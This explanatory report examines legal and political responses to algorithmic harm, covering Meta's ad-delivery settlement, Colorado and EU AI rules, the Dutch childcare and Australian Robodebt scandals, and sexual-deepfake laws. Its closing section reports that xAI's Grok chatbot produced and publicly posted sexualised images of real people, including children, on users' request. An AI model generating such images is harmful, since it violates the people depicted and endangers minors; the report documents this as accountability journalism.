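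None of these rulings settled whether Workday's tools reject older applicants more often. But the case has put legal pressure on the company that can change the software, which New York City's audit law did not attempt. The strongest point in Workday's favor is that a vendor may be held responsible for criteria its customers chose. Whether Workday should be responsible probably depends on how much each product, rather than the customer, determines the screening results, which evidence in the case could reveal.

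### A rights claim with an engineering remedy

The US government's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, began with a similar complaint but ended very differently. From 2016 onward, ProPublica showed that Facebook's advertising system could keep housing and job ads from some groups. The Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint in 2018 and charged the company with housing discrimination in March 2019, during the first Trump administration. The Justice Department sued and settled on the same day in June 2022.

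Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and accepted limits on how advertisers could choose the audience for housing ads. The penalty went to the government, and the agreement included no payment for people who had missed housing ads.

Limits on advertisers solve only part of the problem. Even when an advertiser asks for everyone in a city, Meta's system picks the users it expects to respond, which can skew the audience by race or sex. Meta therefore agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, or VRS, to correct the delivery of housing ads.

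Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. An impression is one display of an ad. Meta first estimates the *eligible ratio*, each group's share of all the impressions that users in the advertiser's chosen audience received in the previous 30 days. It then measures the *delivery ratio*, each group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

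Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible impressions, but the ad goes 40 percent to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 percent. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

VRS narrows the gap by adjusting bids. Ads compete in an auction each time a user could see one, and an ad's total value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will act on it, plus a quality score. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 2, an estimated chance of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.12, so it loses to an ad with a value of 0.14. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the value rises to 0.17 and the housing ad wins. VRS raises or lowers bids as each measurement comes in.

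Meta and the department agreed in January 2023 on the share of housing ads that had to stay under a variance of 10 or 5 percent. Guidehouse, a reviewer that Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked the results every four months. In *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse found that Meta was above every target for May to August 2024.

| Measure | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
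|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse worked from summary data that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads in pairs, one with VRS and one without. They labeled ordinary ads, such as one for a hair product, as housing ads to switch VRS on. In all 18 tests for race, the variance was above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with it. This result is a little weaker than it looks because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios. They estimated the ratios from the average delivery of the VRS ads, which makes those ads likely to score well. But the tests do show that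 VRS changed who saw the ads.

Across 36 pairs of ads, those with VRS also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 percent. In four of six tests with the hair ad, both of the groups compared saw it less. This is "leveling down", or making outcomes more equal by reducing what the better-off group gets. Each ad cost only $20, so the effect on large campaigns could be different.

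Some of the weaknesses are in the targets. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a variance of zero. Every ad also counts equally, however many impressions it gets. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving out the largest 19 percent of ads, which account for about 79 percent of impressions. They did not find that Meta had done this. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, added that VRS does not protect against discrimination by disability or national origin, or against discrimination toward people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once.

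Meta had also volunteered to use VRS on job and credit ads, but without binding targets. When the researchers labeled the hair ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without VRS. Meta had the same tool for all three kinds of ad, so the legal duty probably explains much of the difference.

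When the Justice Department agreed the targets, it announced that court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. Public reporting faded well before then. In December 2025 the department's web page on the Meta case listed no reviewer's report after the fifth, which Guidehouse had updated in December 2024. The limits on advertisers appear to have outlasted the oversight. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still bars advertisers from choosing an audience for housing, job and financial ads by sex or postcode. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only trivial edits to Meta's help page on such ads between 28 June and 1 August.

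It is much harder to tell whether VRS still runs. The agreement did not require Meta to keep it after the term ended, and advertisers never see its adjustments. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired test. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, has sued Meta over ads for education, which VRS did not cover. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the suit as the first of its kind and notes that it relies on local civil rights and consumer protection law, which can be enforced without the federal government's help.

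### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal help had become unreliable by then. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever the law allowed. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the EEOC's guidance on hiring algorithms, which the agency had cited in support of Mobley, was later deleted.

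The order rests on the argument that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their workforce by race, which is itself discrimination. Supporters of disparate impact reply that an employer can defend a practice that produces unequal results by showing that the job requires it, a rule that grew out of a 1971 Supreme Court case about tests unrelated to the work. They also point out that software has no intentions, so a law that requires intent would rarely cover a program that learned its bias from old hiring records.

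The agencies followed the order over the next year. The EEOC gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. In December the Justice Department repealed regulations that had let it act against recipients of federal money over unequal effects without proof of intent. The housing department proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rules in January 2026.

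An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still sue, which is why Mobley's case continued. But they have lost the help of a federal agency that could investigate without first winning access to evidence in court, and that matters most to people who cannot find a lawyer.

A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, gave "bias" another meaning. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a main source of distortion. The complaint had some basis, as when Google's image generator drew people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers in 2024. But in this account the victim is a reader who gets a slanted answer, and the remedy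 is a contract term requiring the two principles, which a model could meet while still ranking older job applicants last.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act tried to protect people before any lawsuit by requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. This included unlawful unequal effects as well as intentional discrimination. Companies that used such systems had to assess them regularly. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

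Governor Jared Polis signed it but objected in his signing statement that it regulated results regardless of intent. He spent the next two years asking legislators to revise it. Technology companies and smaller businesses complained about the cost of the assessments. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act until June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and the Justice Department challenged a provision that exempted efforts to increase diversity from the definition of discrimination.

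On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported that it omits the bias audits and the provision the department had challenged. Companies must instead give notice before using automated technology in a consequential decision and explain any adverse decision within 30 days. People can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a company must provide that review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The attorney general must also give the company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation is knowing or repeated.

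The new law is closer to the textbook rights frame than the old one, since it gives people notice, reasons and a way to challenge decisions. Yet it would do little for the older applicants in the invented pharmacy case. A 57-year-old could learn that software had ranked her low and ask a recruiter to look again. Correcting her data would not help, because the data were accurate and the fault was in how the program weighted them. The law would not require any company to check whether applicants over 50 fail three times as often as younger ones.

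The bill passed with support from both parties, and Polis's office said it came out of extensive discussion and would keep Colorado a top state for innovation. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the law for exempting many of the industries most likely to use such systems and for including no right to sue. It also connects the revision to federal pressure on the states. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general must write rules on consumer rights before then, and these could determine whether human review is a real second look or a formality.

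### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines rights with product regulation. It lists "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement. Suppliers of systems for these uses must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems also have duties, and some people affected by a decision can demand an explanation. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are not part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device.

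They now start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The final version came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act and describes its aims as cutting the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged implementation problems.

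The main problem was that the technical standards for compliance were late, and several member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the duties. A company that built its own compliance system in 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standards arrived. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed the wider package, which also included changes to data protection law, because they regarded it as a major rollback of digital rights. The objection to delaying the high-risk duties is that it harms people who had no part in making the standards late. For 16 more months, employers can rank applicants with systems that nobody has had to examine for bias under the Act. The delay also rewards companies that did not prepare, at the expense of those that did.

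In the meantime, EU data protection law lets applicants contest significant decisions that a machine makes alone and ask for a human to step in. That right is much weaker when a recruiter makes the final choice from a list the machine has ranked, which is common in hiring.

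## Who answers when a government's own algorithm does the harm?

New York's audit law and Colorado's new statute put public officials in charge of policing companies. That arrangement doesn't work when the harmful system belongs to the government, because the state then writes the rules, runs the software, decides whether to prosecute and pays the damages out of taxes. Scandals in the Netherlands and Australia raised the question of who answers in that case. In both countries, a benefits agency used automated methods to select people and demand money they often did not owe, and the government's own lawyers had warned that something was wrong.

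### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parent's estimate of income and hours, and corrects the amount afterwards. In 2013 journalists reported that a gang had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses to collect benefits, and members of parliament demanded tougher action against fraud.

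The tax authority set up an anti-fraud team that investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers. At one agency in Eindhoven it cut off more than 200 families. The authority also began using a risk-classification model that learned from past cases to score applications. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications, but according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* they received no explanation of why a score was high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

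The financial ruin came from the rule officials applied after picking parents for a check, not from the selection itself. A parent who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill lost the right to the whole allowance. Someone who had received €12,000 and could not document a payment of €300 might have to return all €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with public bodies, upheld this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as guilty of intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans.

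An engineer could have removed nationality from the model and equalised its error rates across groups, but the tax authority would still have ruined families, though the harm would have been spread more evenly across the population.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memo arguing that it had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020.

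### The SyRI ruling

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was separate from the system behind the scandal, though accounts often confuse the two. A 2014 law let Dutch public bodies pool up to 17 categories of personal data, including work, tax, debt and housing records, for software to flag addresses with a raised risk of fraud. Agencies used SyRI in a handful of mostly poor neighbourhoods. Several civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state.

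On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud, but objected that this one had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so outsiders could not check how the system worked. Residents also did not learn when the system had flagged them. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

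The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had misjudged anyone, because its secrecy was enough for them to win. Eric Loomis, who challenged a secret formula in Wisconsin, won only a printed warning for future defendants. The Hague ruling went much further, but it applied only to the future. It awarded no compensation and did nothing for parents who were still repaying money to the tax authority.

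### A resignation and two fines

Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, together with a few persistent members of parliament, brought the childcare cases to light. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee under Chris van Dam published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It blamed ministers and officials, parliament itself for passing a law that made no allowance for hardship, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh interpretation of that law for years.

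Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, with an election already due that March. Rutte's party won the election, and he led the next government. The consequences were greater for Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, who had left in December 2019, and for Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, who gave up the leadership of the Labour party.

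The Dutch data protection authority treated the same events as breaches of data law. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that held more than 270,000 people, many of them without good reason. It had no power over the rule that turned a missing receipt into a five-figure debt. The finance ministry paid the fines to the treasury, so taxpayers neither gained nor lost money.

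### Paying the parents back

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim after a light first check. Ministers wanted to pay quickly after years of disbelieving parents. A fuller assessment would follow, and parents with larger losses could claim more. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament, reports the operation's progress.

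| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Recognised victims, end of 2025 | 43,753 |
| Total spent, to end of 2025 | about €6.9 billion |
| Total budgeted | €11.3 billion |
| Minimum payment, and average after full assessment | €30,000 and about €40,400 |
| Court-ordered deadlines for decisions, and how many the agency missed | 17,937 and 14,083 |
| Staff of the recovery agency, March 2026 | 1,593 full-time posts |

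The basic awards account for just over €1.7 billion, or a quarter of the money spent by the end of 2025. The rest covers further damages, parents' debts, help from municipalities and running the operation, among other things.

Delay has become a separate grievance. The agency missed nearly four in five of the deadlines that judges set, and in June 2026 the Council of State found that it had become gridlocked. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reported in August that a second district court would nevertheless keep imposing penalty payments for late decisions.

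Sandra Palmen, whose memo her superiors had ignored, is now the state secretary in charge of recovery. She wants every parent entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. Four in five parents choose to claim through a foundation that bases damages on their own account of events, although the ministry's online route is about three times as fast. The foundation was closing about 300 cases a month in September and needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

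The number of real victims is also in doubt. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarised NRC's findings that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings and that the extra cases had slowed help for real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the compensation. If the figure is right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people, and fewer than 24,000 parents were real victims, close to the estimate of about 26,000 that circulated in 2020.

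Such mistakes were a consequence of using a light check. A stricter one would have subjected parents again to the suspicion that caused the scandal, and even with the light check, 14,805 parents failed who were later recognised in the full assessment.

The courts are still working out who counts as a victim. On 25 November 2026 the Hague District Court held the state liable to the children of one affected mother (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The benefit rules protect the parent who applies, so the state's admitted wrong to the mother did not automatically extend to her children. But the state had taken back large sums over eight years, could foresee what this would do to the family, and had a duty under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to weigh the children's interests. The court called the case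 exceptional and said the ruling does not cover all children. A week later, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), members of three parties, put questions to the state secretary about the ruling.

### A register and a small watchdog

In 2020, Parliament softened the benefits law so that officials could reduce repayment demands that would cause serious hardship. That change dealt most directly with what had ruined people, while the institutions that came out of the scandal deal with algorithms.

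The Dutch national Algorithm Register went online in December 2022 with just over a hundred entries and held roughly a thousand by the second half of 2025. Public bodies use it to describe what their systems do and what data they use, though no general law requires them to. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations in 2024 and counted 433 AI systems, of which about 5 percent appeared in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems.

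An honest register entry for the tax authority's model might have exposed the nationality input years earlier. But the officials who ran the model would have had to write that entry, and they had little reason to think they were doing anything wrong. A register is most informative about agencies that are already careful. It also carries the risk that Gaikwad and colleagues call "legitimacy before protection".

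In January 2023 the data protection authority opened a unit to coordinate oversight of algorithms. The government planned to give it €1 million in its first year, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026. Compensation for the childcare scandal averaged about €3.6 million a day between 2021 and 2025. The unit publishes regular reports on AI risks and brings together regulators for finance, health, work and other fields. It cannot stop a system itself, but the authority can use data protection law.

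### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it set out to build a better model. Its project, Smart Check, is one of the fairest tests so far of the engineering frame inside a public agency. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025 from the city's data and documents.

Smart Check scored new welfare applications to help decide which to examine more closely. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more real errors. Its developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how much each input adds to a score, so that caseworkers would not get scores without explanations, as the tax authority's officials had. The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefit claims, assets and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, and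 also postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants. The inputs did not include migration background, but caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate in the past, and a model can learn patterns in those choices from other inputs. They then reweighted the data, so that some past cases counted more and others less, until the gap had mostly closed.

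In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check was now biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being better at finding the applications with errors. The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had opposed the project throughout. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, on which the city had spent about half a million euros.

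The pilot is good evidence that a public agency can hold itself to an engineering standard. Amsterdam decided beforehand what counted as failure, measured it, and stopped. The tax authority had done none of this. But the three-month pilot was small, with few applicants wrongly flagged in each group, so some of the reversal may have been chance.

The developers struggled partly because of the problem that Chouldechova's formula describes, and partly because the people who applied in 2023 differed from those in the training data. A model balanced on old cases can become unbalanced on new ones, so somebody has to keep measuring it for as long as it runs. The Participation Council instead questioned whether welfare applicants needed this much suspicion at all, which no result from the pilot could have answered. Stopping the project did not answer that question either, because the city went back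 to the judgement of its caseworkers, whose past choices had supplied the training data.

### Robodebt, a scandal without machine learning

Australia's scheme used only arithmetic. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an inquiry by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, sets out the steps:

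1. Take a person's income for the whole year from tax office records.
2. Divide it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. Compare this average with the earnings the person reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not hide income.
5. If they cannot, demand repayment.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program counts this average as undeclared income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the program calculates a debt of A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

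An engineer who checked the software's sums would have found no error, but the scheme did not assess what people earned in each fortnight, as social security law required. It also made people prove their own earnings, which made the harm worse. Because the scheme went back to 2010–11, they had to find payslips from casual jobs they had left years before.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. A cabinet committee approved the robodebt scheme in March 2015, based on a proposal that did not mention averaging. After an outcry in late 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. It ran until the government's Solicitor-General advised against it in September 2019. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage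 Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The journalist Anthony Klan puts the number of people above 500,000. Some of those affected took their own lives.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", and the prime minister repeated those words in a statement the same day (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

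### What proof of knowledge was worth

The payments to Robodebt's victims changed as the explanation of the harm changed. In 2021 a Federal Court judge approved the first settlement of a class action, worth about A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. He wrote that one should usually believe in a blunder, even a massive one, over a conspiracy, which made the harm inadvertent in Deborah Stone's terms.

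The Royal Commission then published evidence that some officials had known of the legal problem. Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm, used that evidence to appeal against the settlement in 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, with up to A$73.5 million more for legal and administration costs. Fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027, and payments to people who want an individual assessment start in mid-2028. The scheme was intended to save money but has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

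Once there was proof of knowledge, the same harm brought further compensation of more than four times the original amount. Politics probably helped too. The government that settled in 2025 had been in opposition while the scheme ran, and Attorney-General Rowland's announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, blamed her opponents' "heartless and disastrous policies". A government defending its own record might have fought the appeal for years.

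### Why nobody stood trial

Neither scandal has led to the criminal conviction of a minister or an official. Australia came closest, when the Royal Commission referred some people for disciplinary action and six to the anti-corruption commission.

The disciplinary inquiry examined 16 people and found that 12 had broken the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Only the four still in the public service were sanctioned. Two former department heads, who had already left, committed 25 of the breaches. ACOSS, the national body for community welfare groups, noted that their only penalty was a duty to disclose the findings if they seek government work.

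The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six, saying the Royal Commission had already covered the matter. It began work in April 2025, after its own watchdog criticised that decision. In March 2026 it found that two retired officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who sponsored the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) took the result as clearing him of that allegation.

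The commission then explained why it would not send Withnell and Wilson to prosecutors. It could make findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The most useful admissions also could not serve as evidence, because Australian law lets the commission force people to answer its questions but mostly bars prosecutors from using the answers against them. An inquiry with such powers learns far more than the police could, but it can make a conviction harder. That trade-off seems reasonable where a scandal involves hundreds of people and no one outside understands it, though it lets down victims who wanted to see somebody punished.

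In 2020 the Dutch finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors over possible discrimination and extortion by officials. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation in January 2021. Dutch courts treat the state as immune from prosecution for its own acts, and ministers can face trial for offences in office only if the government or the lower house orders it.

Even without these barriers, the crime frame fits such cases badly, because knowledge in a large agency is divided among its staff. A lawyer may know that a practice is unlawful while the software designer knows only the specification and the official who signs the letters knows only that the file scored high. Applying a bad rule in good faith is not a crime. Withnell and Wilson were exceptions because the commission could show what each had known and which officials each had misled. No one was found corrupt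 for the averaging itself.

The bodies that did assign blame mostly blamed what they had the power to examine. The Hague court was asked about a statute and found the statute at fault, and the Dutch data regulator found unlawful data processing. Van Dam's committee could examine every branch of the state and blamed all of them, which was probably accurate but left no one in particular to answer for the harm. The Australian disciplinary inquiry could judge only individuals. The APSC's *Executive summary* of that inquiry faults "a relatively small number of public servants" for lacking courage and curiosity, although the cabinet had wanted savings and an ombudsman had cleared the scheme.

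## What did making sexual deepfakes a crime change?

Nobody stood trial over the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals, partly because few officials had both known the whole scheme and meant to harm anyone. Responsibility for a sexual deepfake is usually clearer, because one person uses software to turn a photograph of someone else into a fake nude image and then shares it. Legislators in several countries made this a crime, and they acted much faster than they had on biased hiring software. The new offences gave police a reason to act when a victim came to them. They fitted less well in the winter of 2025–26, when a company's own chatbot, Grok, made and posted sexual images of real people.

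### Why legislators chose criminal law

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Two years later the security company Deeptrace classed 96 percent of the deepfake videos it found online as non-consensual pornography. The early victims were mostly famous, but by 2023 cheap apps had made ordinary people easy targets. That October a boy at a Texas high school made fake nude images of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several of her friends and spread them on Snapchat. The images stayed online for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. In January 2024 a fake explicit image of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X before the platform removed it.

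Sexual deepfakes fit what Deborah Stone calls an intentional causal story, in which someone causes harm on purpose. The offender chose a particular victim, and people can see the harm without statistics, which they would need in the case of an older applicant whom a program ranked last. A prosecutor also doesn't need access to the model, because the important facts are who chose the photograph and who shared the result. Nearly every US state already punished people who shared real intimate images without consent, so a law on fakes seemed to close a gap.

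Cruz, a Republican, and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. Melania Trump campaigned for it, the Senate passed it without objection, and the House passed it by 409 to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Meta, Google and X also supported it, which was probably easier for them because the Act makes the user the offender and requires platforms only to respond to complaints.

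### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Act contains a set of federal crimes and a separate duty for platforms, with different enforcers.

Under the criminal part, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published an intimate image of an identifiable person online. If the image is a fake of an adult, they must also show that:

- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed, in a public or commercial setting, what it shows;
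- it is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

The maximum sentence for publishing a sexual deepfake is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish one is also a crime. The law covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture.

The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake of an adult but does not share it. It also defines "intimate" as nudity or sexual activity, so it does not cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she finds the picture degrading.

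The platform duty applies mainly to sites and apps built around users' posts. Since 19 May 2026, these platforms have had to give people a way to request removal and take down the image, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

Suppose a 16-year-old finds a fake nude of herself on a video site at nine on Monday morning and immediately sends a signed removal request. The site has until nine on Wednesday morning to remove the image and any reposts of the same file that it knows about. If a classmate generates a new image from the same photograph on Thursday, the girl must send another request. If the site ignores her, she can report it to the FTC but cannot sue it under the Act.

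A site's duty to remove an image does not depend on the criminal offence. The site must act even if nobody finds out who posted the image, which gives victims a considerable advantage over relying on a police report.

### Britain and South Korea go further

Other countries have made more of the steps before and after publication into crimes.

| | US, Take It Down Act | England and Wales | South Korea |
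|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years |
| Making one without sharing it | Not covered | Crime since February 2026, as is asking someone to make one | Up to 7 years |
| Possessing or viewing one | Not covered | Not covered | Up to 3 years |

Sharing a sexual deepfake has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024. Parliament made creating or requesting one an offence in June 2025, but ministers did not bring those offences into force until February 2026, after the Grok images had spread. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the maker wanted to humiliate anyone, only that he intentionally made the image without consent and without reasonably believing he had consent. The offence of requesting an image matters because many people who want one ask or pay a stranger to make it.

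In August 2024, reports emerged that Telegram chat rooms in South Korea, many of them organised by school, were trading fake sexual images of pupils and teachers. Within weeks the National Assembly responded by making it a crime to possess, buy, store or view such images. It also stopped requiring prosecutors to prove that a maker intended to distribute them. Some rooms had huge audiences, and police can now pursue members who only watched. The drawback is that a teenager who opens a link out of curiosity may now be prosecuted under the same law as a collector.

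### Arrests, sentences and warning letters

South Korea has the clearest record of enforcement. Police caught 682 suspects in deepfake cases in 2024, about four in five of them teenagers. In the twelve months to October 2025 they recorded about 1,550 cases, which may reflect more offending, more reporting or more police effort. The heaviest sentences have gone to adults. A Seoul court sentenced the main offender in a case involving graduates of Seoul National University to ten years in prison, which an appeal court cut to nine. Police had shelved the investigation more than once, and the victims found him only with help from an activist who infiltrated his chats.

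In the United States, the first conviction under the Take It Down Act came in April 2026, when a man from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing fake sexual images, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. Prosecutors could have pursued him without the Act, since cyberstalking alone carries up to five years in prison, more than the new offence. The Act probably matters more when someone posts a single image and never contacts the victim.

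The FTC began with letters from its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to more than a dozen large companies, including Meta, Reddit and Snapchat, in the week before the platform duty took effect. On 20 May it warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), the FTC urged them to comply immediately. They faced penalties of up to $53,088 per offence if they refused.

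ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* describes the letters as instructions to the sites to stop offering the tools. But the Act requires platforms to remove images on request and does not ban the tools themselves. A service that sends a finished picture straight to its customer's phone may have nothing on its site to remove. The letters may have frightened some operators, but the Act is poorly suited to their business.

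The FTC's September guide, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), directs people to a complaints page if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. New York City's hiring law also relied on complaints and received almost none, but victims of intimate-image abuse are better placed to complain because they can see that the image is still online.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the 48-hour rule works because the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse. Better figures exist for images of children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports from US companies, received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Each report is a tip about a file or an account, so these figures do not give the number of offenders or victims.

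### Grok and the users who prompted it

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, has its own account on X, the social network he also controls. In late 2025 X added Grok's image editor to the network. Users could ask Grok for a sexualised version of a photograph someone else had posted, and Grok would post the result publicly.

The number of images is uncertain. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) counts at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. That figure comes from a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that Grok had posted millions of sexualised images, more than 20,000 of them depicting children. Some of those pictures may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, but there are far more of them than a boy with an app could produce.

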